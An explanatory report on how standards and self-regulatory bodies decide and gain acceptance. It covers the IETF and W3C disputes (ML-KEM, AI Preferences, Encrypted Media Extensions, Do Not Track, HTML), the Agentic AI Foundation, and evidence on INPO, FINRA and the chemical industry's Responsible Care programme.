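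The dispute over procedure is about how the chairs judged consensus. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, Bernstein (2025) accused them of getting both the procedure and the conclusion wrong. A reviewer who examined the matter at the IESG's request agreed with the chairs that there had been rough consensus to adopt the draft (IETF, 2025). Bernstein kept appealing, and the IAB denied his most recent appeal in June 2026.

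Bernstein also complains on his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), that repeated last calls favour people "who can afford to keep showing up". He counts 22 objectors in February and says objectors had to restate their case each time, while supporters could write "+1". On a campaign page, cr.yp.to (2026), he accuses the NSA of packing the third call, citing a supportive message from an NSA employee who had never posted to the list before. If the chairs followed Resnick, they would give no weight to a bare message of support, whether it came from the NSA or from one of Bernstein's readers.

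However, the chairs did put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise, while acknowledging that raw counts don't establish rough consensus (Ivezic, 2026, *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*). Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked how the chairs had reached this figure. They refused to release any further analysis.

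Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction that nobody can check. That seems right. If the fraction influenced the decision, people need to know whom the chairs counted as experts. If it did not, the chairs should instead have explained why they considered each main objection answered. The group did respond to some critics. One who had wanted more formal analysis wrote that a later draft resolved his technical objections, and another prompted a warning about random-number generators that was included in the final changes.

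The working copy of *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was still an Internet-Draft in September. If the IESG approves it, opponents can appeal again. Even if they lose, browser makers and website owners can go on using the hybrid.

### The AI Preferences group

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The IETF made this convention a standard in 2022. But a newspaper can't use robots.txt to let a company index an article for search while asking it not to train an AI model on it. In early 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group, with Nottingham as one of its two chairs, to make that possible. The group is defining a vocabulary for different uses of content and a way to attach a preference to a page or a whole site.

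The hardest problem is how to distinguish between uses. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links. Publishers would like to keep their content out of these answers without vanishing from search results, but search companies have reasons not to separate the two. The group was due to finish in August 2025 but missed that date, and at the end of the year neither document was a standard.

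Rough consensus is poorly suited to this dispute. If five people object that a protocol will clog the network, engineers can test whether they are right. But even if a publisher is right that a definition will reduce its readership, the group still has to decide whose loss matters more.

Voluntary adoption will also be a different kind of test here. A router manufacturer needs its products to work with everyone else's, but an AI company that ignores a newspaper's preference gets more training data. Millions of websites could adopt the standard and achieve nothing unless AI companies chose to honour it or a court made them. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement, so companies' willingness to honour the standard will depend on their reputations, their negotiations with publishers, and laws such as the EU's copyright rules, which let owners reserve their rights in machine-readable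 form.

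## How the W3C decides, and the disputes that tested it

The IETF's protocols carry data to a browser. Many of the rules for what the browser does with that data, such as how it lays out a page, come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994. The W3C calls its standards Recommendations and, like the IETF, can't make anyone follow them. Unlike the IETF, it has members who pay annual fees, which *Web Consortium's failures show limits of self-regulation* (Malcolm, 2013) put at between thousands and tens of thousands of dollars.

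Each member organisation has one representative on the Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed standards. The committee also elects the Advisory Board, which looks after the W3C's own rules, and most members of the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web. Paid staff, known as the Team, organise the work.

The W3C also differs in its patent policy. According to its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), participants who develop a Recommendation commit to license their patents for it without charging royalties. Without such a policy, there might be no free browsers. If a company owned a patent on scrolling and charged 10 cents a copy, for example, a free browser with 100 million users would owe it $10 million.

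| | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Anyone who joins an email list | Representatives of member organisations, and experts the W3C invites |
| Patents | Participants must disclose relevant patents but may charge for them | Participants license the patents a standard needs free of charge |
| Who hears objections | The steering group, then the architecture board | A Council, then the members if enough of them support an appeal |

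### From a director to a council

For most of the W3C's history, Berners-Lee had the last word as its Director. Reagle, a member of staff, explained in *The W3C (and IETF)*, notes for a Harvard class, that members' "votes" informed the Director's decision. Berners-Lee's authority was the kind that Weber traced to faith in a person, and the W3C had to replace it as he withdrew. In a summary of its early experiments, the W3C noted that any new mechanism would need the same confidence from the community that the Director had.

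After five trials, members approved rules in 2023 that transferred objections to a Council made up of the two elected boards and the chief executive (W3C (2023)). Under a revision that members approved in August 2025, board members may still discuss an objection to their own board's decision but can no longer vote on it (Le Hegaret (2025)).

### One objection, step by step

In 2025 a W3C working group was designing a way for websites to request digital identity documents, such as a driving licence on a phone, through the browser. Some of these licences use a format that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes in a document it sells. In November the group decided to make that document a *normative* reference, which means that developers who want to support these licences must follow it and therefore need a copy.

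Brian Campbell, a participant from the software company Ping Identity, had argued against this many times but did not object when the group recorded its decision. The group's chairs overruled a later objection in January 2026. Campbell (2026) replied, "Consensus reached through the attrition of dissenting voices is not a healthy model." He also thought the W3C was giving up one of its few chances to press ISO for free access.

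A formal objection based on Campbell's email followed in February. Anyone may file one, whether or not they belong to the W3C, but they must explain what is wrong with the decision. The W3C's guide to the procedure says that objectors bear the burden of persuasion and should not expect the Council to do their research.

The Team first looks for a settlement. If it can't find one, it writes a report for the Council. In this case, *Team report on the Formal Objection to the use of Normative References* (Lafon, 2026) found that older W3C standards already depended on ISO documents that were not free, including one on how to write dates. It recommended keeping the reference, asking ISO to make the relevant part free, and reconsidering the reference once developers had tried the standard.

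Before a Council meets, its potential members vote on whether anyone's involvement would compromise the decision. They can also give up their own seats. Marcos Cáceres, an editor of the proposed standard, did so here. The Council then deliberates in private. It aims for unanimity but can decide by a simple majority.

In June 2026 the Council unanimously overruled the objection. It agreed with the objector that relying on a paid document makes a standard harder to review and build (W3C (2026)). But governments were already issuing licences that used the ISO format, and without the reference, developers might exchange those licences by less secure routes outside the browser. The Council called its decision a narrow exception. It recommended requiring any group that wants another exception to record why it needs the paid document, whether a free one exists, and who would be shut out.

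Members have three weeks to appeal against a Council's decision. If at least 5 per cent of the Advisory Committee supports the appeal, the whole committee votes. Since the W3C (2025) revision, appeal votes with low turnout must meet a higher threshold.

Campbell lost, but he got a reasoned answer that anyone can check, which critics of the IETF's ML-KEM decision are still asking for. Few objectors do better. The W3C lists ten completed cases under the permanent system. A full Council overruled the objectors in five and upheld an objection in one. In three others, the potential Council members adopted the Team's recommendation, and in the last they left the decision to the chief executive. These figures don't prove bias, because the Team probably settles many of the easier objections before a Council forms. But an outsider who objects still has to persuade a body elected mostly by paying members.

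### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film companies want to stop viewers from copying streamed films. Websites used to rely on plugins for this, such as Microsoft's Silverlight, which people installed separately. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) moved the job into the browser. When a page encounters an encrypted film, it uses EME to get a licence request from a decryption module, sends the request to the film service, and passes the reply back to the module, which unlocks the film. The W3C standardised this exchange but not the module, which is usually proprietary.

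The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined the W3C, opposed the project from the start. By 2017 it was concentrating on laws against bypassing copy protection. In the United States and many other countries, these laws can apply even when the purpose is otherwise lawful, so a researcher who finds a security hole in a decryption module may risk a lawsuit. The EFF wanted W3C members to sign a covenant not to use these laws against legitimate activities. It gave the example of software that could scan a whole film catalogue for flashing lights and warn people with epilepsy, but would have to bypass EME to do so.

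Berners-Lee approved EME without a covenant on 6 July 2017. He thought EME was better for users than the alternatives, partly because of security and privacy (InfoQ (2017)). The EFF appealed, arguing that nobody had formally put the covenant to the members. The W3C had said earlier that an overwhelming majority of participants rejected the covenant. Both may be right, since the W3C could have sounded out the people in the discussion without polling its members.

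By the end of July, more than 5 per cent of members had backed a vote (Mercier (2017)). The writer Cory Doctorow, who represented the EFF at the W3C, called it the first appeal in the organisation's history (quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017)). In September, 108 members (58 per cent of those who took part) supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. More than half of the W3C's members did not take part. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF immediately resigned. In its letter, the EFF said the W3C had lent the project "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority" (CircleID (2017)).

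The W3C had a reasonable defence. Studios were going to encrypt their films anyway, and a browser can protect viewers from a harmful module better than from a plugin. EME also preserves captions and audio descriptions, and no browser has to include it (W3C (2017)). The defence doesn't fully answer the EFF, whose epilepsy example was about people who want to create new aids for disabled viewers, rather than the existing aids that EME carries. But it does explain why someone who dislikes copy protection might still have voted for the standard.

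In *‘Lowering your standards’?*, Mason (2019) assessed how the W3C had conducted the debate by analysing messages from its mailing lists for qualities such as whether participants gave reasons and treated one another with respect. He drew these criteria from deliberative democratic theory, the tradition that led Froomkin to praise the IETF, but concluded that the W3C lacked procedural legitimacy. Because the W3C saw itself as a purely technical coordinator, it marginalised objections of principle. The objection that copy protection had no place in a web standard, unlike a report of a bug in EME, gave the group nothing to fix.

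Mason's conclusion calls for caution because he studied one exceptionally bitter dispute, and his findings may not apply to how the W3C handles less contentious standards, such as one for fonts. Defenders could also reply that browser engineers have no mandate to make copyright policy, and that rejecting EME on principle would have been a policy decision. This objection is weaker because approving EME was a policy decision too.

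Mason says the affair substantially damaged the W3C's reputation. It did not hurt adoption of EME, since most browsers had included it before the vote. In Black's terms, the W3C lost standing with one legitimacy community, digital rights campaigners, but kept it with the companies that build browsers and sell films.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that attached a short request not to be tracked to the data the browser sent to websites. In 2011 the W3C set up a group to define the signal and how websites and advertisers should respond to it. Browser makers could add the signal easily, and the main ones did, but complying would have required advertisers to give up data that helped them sell advertisements.

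In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, said its members didn't have to honour a signal that users had not chosen. The following summer Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford and one of the most active consumer advocates in the group, resigned over its lack of progress. The alliance left soon afterwards. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard, because too few companies had implemented the signal or planned to.

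Malcolm, a consumer advocate, thought the failure had damaged the W3C's credibility, but he mainly blamed the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission. In his view, they should have decided a political question themselves instead of handing it to an industry body, and the W3C was wrong to accept the job.

Later events support him. Global Privacy Control, a newer browser signal, is technically very similar, but California requires many businesses to treat it as a legal request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal.

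### The HTML split

In the early 2000s the W3C was working on XHTML 2, a tidier replacement for HTML, the language of web pages. Existing pages would not have worked with it. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera, which both made browsers, proposed extending HTML instead, so it could support applications such as webmail. Most of those who voted opposed the idea. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

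The browser makers then built what WHATWG specified. In 2007 the W3C adopted WHATWG's draft as the starting point for its own HTML5, and two years later it announced the end of XHTML 2. But the two bodies could not agree on whether to correct the standard continually, as WHATWG did, or issue dated editions, as the W3C did, and for years they published competing versions. Van Kesteren, who edited standards for WHATWG, complained in *W3C TPAC* (2012) that the W3C's process suited lawyers better than anyone else, and that a "more stable" edition usually had known bugs.

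The lawyers' concern was reasonable, though, because a company that promises not to charge for its patents wants to know exactly which text the promise covers. When WHATWG adopted a formal patent policy in 2017, it too began publishing regular snapshots for this purpose.

In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of HTML, the standard on which the web began. WHATWG's version became the only one, though the W3C kept the right to review snapshots of it and endorse them as Recommendations. A steering group from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla oversees WHATWG. The W3C is still responsible for many other web standards, including CSS, the language for page layout.

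### Why large implementers hold a veto

Browser makers could leave the W3C and still decide how HTML developed, because people use the HTML that their browsers support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) could also leave, but it had no browser and so lacked this power. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) went ahead without it.

A browser maker's power to veto a feature also depends on its share of users. Suppose three browsers have 65, 20 and 15 per cent of users. A new feature earns a website $1 for each visitor who can use it, but costs 50 cents per visitor, whether or not they can use it. If the largest browser leaves the feature out, the website earns an average of 35 cents per visitor, which is less than the cost, so few sites will adopt it. If the smallest browser leaves it out, the website earns an average of 85 cents, and the feature will probably spread anyway. Mozilla was in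 roughly the smallest browser's position over EME. It disliked copy protection, but in 2014 it decided to support EME because it feared that people who couldn't watch films in Firefox would switch browsers.

A full Council has upheld only one objection, and that formal victory achieved little against this kind of veto. The Vibration API lets a website make a phone vibrate. Firefox and Apple's browser engine no longer supported it, partly because of concerns about whether websites should need the user's permission. In W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025), the Team proposed declaring the standard obsolete. A member objected and the Council agreed, so the Vibration API is still a Recommendation. But the Council could not make any company restore the feature. According to Le Hégaret's *Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification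 as Obsolete Recommendation*, it also predicted that some members would oppose further work without a plan to get the feature into several major browsers. WHATWG's rules normally require at least two browser makers to support a new feature before it goes into a standard.

The veto is not always bad for the public. In the Vibration case, the companies that withheld support had privacy concerns that many users would share. The veto also has limits, since a browser maker can't force websites to use a feature, and a government can override a refusal, as California did with advertisers.

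The W3C can bargain with companies because they value its royalty-free patent commitments, its privacy and accessibility reviews, and its name. It can ask them to accept conditions, but they will do better by working elsewhere if those conditions burden them more than the benefits help them. The EFF thought a covenant was within that limit, just as Campbell thought free access to the ISO document was. The W3C's leaders judged that the companies behind EME would not compromise. Nobody knows who was right, because the W3C never made the covenant a condition of publication. Its position was weak by 2017, when most browsers already had EME, and would have been stronger in 2013, when the companies still needed a common design.

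### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI companies have recently put some of their shared protocols in a new body instead of the IETF or the W3C. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) to connect to tools and data. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the new body with Anthropic, and each contributed a project.

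The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board, and the foundation also lists an intellectual-property lawyer from Anthropic on it. Nalley (2026) reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies had joined at the first opportunity. By August 2026 the foundation had 247 member organisations, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

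This arrangement is closer to WHATWG than to the W3C, because the companies that founded it also build the products that use its protocols. They are unlikely to spend years on a standard that no major company wants, as happened with XHTML 2. As with the IETF's standards, adoption by businesses doesn't show that everyone else affected accepts these companies as rule-makers, including the people whose emails and bank accounts the agents will handle. That acceptance will matter more if the protocols begin to settle policy questions too, such as when an agent must ask its user's permission before passing on personal data.

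## Why firms obey industry self-regulation, and whether it works

Self-regulatory organisations have a harder job than the IETF or the W3C. A company that adopts a shared data format benefits directly, because its product then works with other people's products. Following a safety code costs a company money, and much of the benefit may go to its competitors, so each member would gain most if everyone else followed the rules and it did not.

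### Ten firms with one reputation

Suppose ten firms make the same dangerous product and the public can't tell them apart. A safety effort costs a firm 10 and is worth 3 to each of the ten, including that firm, because preventing accidents protects the whole industry's reputation. If all ten make the effort, each receives 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. But a firm that shirks while the other nine make the effort gains 27. Whatever the others do, a firm is 7 better off shirking, because it saves 10 and loses only 3. If all ten firms shirk for this reason, none of them gains anything. This kind of shirking is called free-riding.

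A penalty above 7 makes complying a better choice for a firm than shirking, provided every shirker pays it. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to be above 14, as in the deterrence model.

Some groups could cooperate without a penalty. If only four firms make the effort, each receives 12 and pays 10. The other six receive 12 without paying, but each of the four still has a reason to continue if it thinks the scheme would collapse without its contribution. A very large firm might even act alone. King and Lenox (2000) suggest in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company like DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would join a safety programme whatever smaller firms did.

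Most industries need a penalty to make firms comply, but an industry body has trouble imposing one. Antitrust law often stops competitors from punishing one another, since they could use that power to hurt a rival. The body can expel a member, but the member then loses only the benefits of membership. If an association's meetings and advice are worth 5 to a firm, the threat of losing them won't outweigh a gain of 7 from breaking the rules. Jennifer Nash adds that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it. An expelled firm also still shares the industry's reputation. The body therefore usually has to rely on someone else, such as an insurer or a government, to impose the penalty.

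Investors behave as if chemical companies share a reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. The firm responsible for an accident lost an average of about 1 per cent of its expected value within five days. Accidents also hurt other firms in the industry, especially after 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The damage to other firms shrank after the industry launched its Responsible Care programme.

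That last result could mean that the programme made factories safer, or only that it reassured investors and neighbours. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who share a fishery have to protect the fish, but a trade association can protect a reputation by trying to change the public's perceptions instead.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

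Nuclear power companies had an unusually strong reason to obey their industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Electricity can also be made from coal or gas, so the public could have given up nuclear power after another accident at any plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one executive said, and the political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from the remark. The companies also had less to gain from cutting corners than most firms do. Taylor and Wolak note in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) that public agencies regulated the plants' revenues, which limited the profit from taking risks.

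Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watching people work and reading records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how the plants compare, and those whose plants rated poorly have to face their peers.

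A poor INPO rating can also cost a company money. The plants buy much of their property insurance from a mutual insurer they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require a plant to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a company that lost its INPO membership could have trouble keeping its licence, which is a much bigger threat than exclusion from a trade association's meetings.

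INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public agency that can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Both bodies put pressure on the owner of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter that blamed its senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

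Rees judged INPO a striking success, and the United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that American plants produced less than 50 per cent of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a plant normally runs whenever it can, so high output suggests that little is breaking down.

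No one knows how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a financial reason to keep their plants running anyway. There are also no non-members to compare with members. In a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with concentrated industries, where nearly every firm joins at once.

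Davis-Besse also shows that INPO can miss things. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage, though it had been growing for years. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had long argued that the NRC yielded too easily to the industry. The group's report *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official.

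Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because INPO's reports are secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could refuse to release the copies INPO had given it. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more open with inspectors, much as trust did in the Australian mines. It also means the public has to judge INPO mainly by the absence of accidents, which is weak evidence when accidents are rare.

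### FINRA and the scandal at its predecessor

American stockbrokers have a self-regulator with much more formal power, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people now propose as a model for AI. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 600,000 individual brokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer trade securities for the public. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, for misleading customers and other failures.

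The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members.

The public members are partly a response to a scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and they keep the difference. In the early 1990s they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest difference was 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, which kept the difference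 at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then resold 1,000 shares could lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were colluding. When newspapers reported this in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft and three other large stocks immediately began quoting prices in odd eighths, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. It also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and gave outsiders more seats on its boards. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

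NASD had almost everything the ten-firm example requires. Membership was compulsory, and the penalties were far above any firm's gain from shirking. But NASD did not want to use them against the dealers. The free-riding model assumes that members all want the rules enforced against one another, but the Nasdaq dealers all profited from the same abuse, at their customers' expense. NASD ignored the abuse until two academics noticed it in public price data.

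FINRA's current record is hard to judge because there is no unregulated group of brokers to compare with its members. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's disciplinary records and found that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The system therefore seems to tolerate many repeat offenders. These figures are available only because FINRA, unlike INPO, publishes its records.

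FINRA's main difficulty now is constitutional. In 2023 it tried to expel a Utah firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that a private body can't use government power in this way. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, because the firm might go out of business before the SEC acted. The court didn't decide Alpine's wider claim that FINRA's officials must meet the constitutional rules for appointing and dismissing government officers. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

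Under these cases, closer SEC control helps FINRA answer the complaint that a private body is exercising public power unsupervised. But it also makes FINRA look more like a government agency, and firms can then demand the protections they would have against one, such as a jury trial. FINRA's penalties are effective because they are compulsory, but that compulsion also exposes FINRA to these challenges.

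### What Responsible Care did to pollution

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the industry's Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. The programme had no inspectors like INPO's and no fines like FINRA's.

Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets. A member had to keep reducing waste but could decide how much, and King and Lenox note that a scheme to save office paper might have qualified. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of their study it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

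Since 1987 American factories have had to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, which let researchers check the results. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, though too few firms joined or left during the period for that test to show much.

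The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

The weakness of this comparison is that firms chose whether to join. A company that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if New Jersey officials press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join the programme. Joining also brings in Dow's Louisiana plant, whose pollution the New Jersey pressure does not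 directly affect. Changes in pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana are therefore better evidence of what membership does.

With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so this amounts to about four years of lost progress. The method fails if companies copy cleaner technology from one plant to another, because pressure in New Jersey would then also affect plants in Louisiana. The size of the estimate also depends on the data and the measure. Their earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, mostly found no effect, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. None of these studies found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average, and that conclusion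 is more secure than any estimate of the harm.

### Why it may have prevented accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

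A programme without penalties could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas much of the harm from a steady leak falls on people downwind. In terms of the ten-firm example, preventing an explosion might be worth 12 to the firm that does it, more than the 10 it costs. Such a firm would act without a penalty once it knew what works, and members could learn this at Responsible Care's many workshops. No study has tested this explanation directly.

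After years of criticism, the association brought in outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005. King and Lenox had thought the programme might need "informed outsiders". In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Certifiers who check a firm's procedures may miss physical faults such as a corroded pipe. Certification may have done more to reduce pollution, which the study did not cover.

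The association reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the programme caused the reduction.

Research on other voluntary environmental schemes is just as divided. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some economists find such schemes quite effective and others find them useless or harmful. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that, on average, participants improved no more than firms that stayed out.

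### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A firm can use this offer to clean up its operations, or to look cooperative while changing little. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kept their promises to police themselves.

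Factories were more likely to follow through on a promise to regulate themselves when inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor compliance records, which an industry most needs to change, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

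Promises made under threat were less reliable, but the ten-firm example depends on a different kind of threat. A factory that promises to reform only because an official has threatened it may do just enough to make the official go away. When the whole industry is regularly inspected, a firm that does the work can expect inspectors to catch competitors that don't. A simpler possible explanation for the finding about threats is that officials threaten the factories least willing to change.

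### Conditions that recur, and how few cases support them

Four conditions recur in accounts of successful self-regulation: someone outside the industry can impose something worse, inspectors check what members do, expulsion hurts the expelled member, and the members are few and alike enough to share the same fate.

| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | The NRC can close a plant, and the public may reject nuclear power | The SEC can overrule FINRA and bring its own cases | Public distrust and possible new laws |
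| Inspection | Teams from INPO and other companies | FINRA's own examiners | Members assess themselves |
| Cost of expulsion | Insurance, and possibly the licence | The right to deal with the public | Small |
| Members | A few dozen companies | More than 3,000 firms | About 180 firms |
| Common fate | Very strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Results | Large improvement, with no comparison group | No comparison group, and many repeat offenders | No fall in pollution due to membership, but probably fewer accidents |

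INPO meets all four conditions, so we can't tell from its record which of them mattered. FINRA has thousands of members, and the collapse of one broker rarely threatens the rest. Taylor and Wolak argue that financial firms as a whole have little reason to fear for their industry's survival, because people regard it as essential to the economy. FINRA functions anyway, which suggests that legal compulsion can replace a common fate. NASD's failure suggests a fifth condition, that the members don't all profit from the abuse they are supposed to prevent. Even inspections and costly expulsion may not always be necessary, since Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without them.

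The list is therefore a reasonable guess based on a handful of organisations, nearly all American. King and Lenox caution that their study, though it covers thousands of facilities, is a single case. Researchers also tend to write books about bodies that survived, so any condition those bodies share may have been just as common among bodies that failed.

The offshore oil industry could have provided another test. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for drilling companies. Its co-chair William Reilly wanted the new body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as Insurance Journal reported in *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its final report, the commission called for more effective government oversight,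 a change in the industry's safety culture, and a body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. In 2011 the institute set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

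## How self-regulatory bodies win and lose public acceptance

Self-regulatory bodies need outsiders' acceptance as well as their members' obedience, because politicians can replace them by passing a law. A safety centre run by the oil industry's lobbying group may suit drilling companies, but it gives coastal residents little reason to trust it.

### How a voluntary scheme earns acceptance

In 2007 the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore proposed that a private certification scheme gains political legitimacy in three phases. At first, firms join only if doing so is profitable. The scheme then tries to attract firms that wouldn't yet profit from joining. Those firms want looser rules, while the campaigners who supported the scheme want to keep the rules strict. In the last phase, both sides treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disagreements and accept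 decisions that go against them. Self-interest explains the first phase well, but by the last phase, members must also think that following the rules is right.

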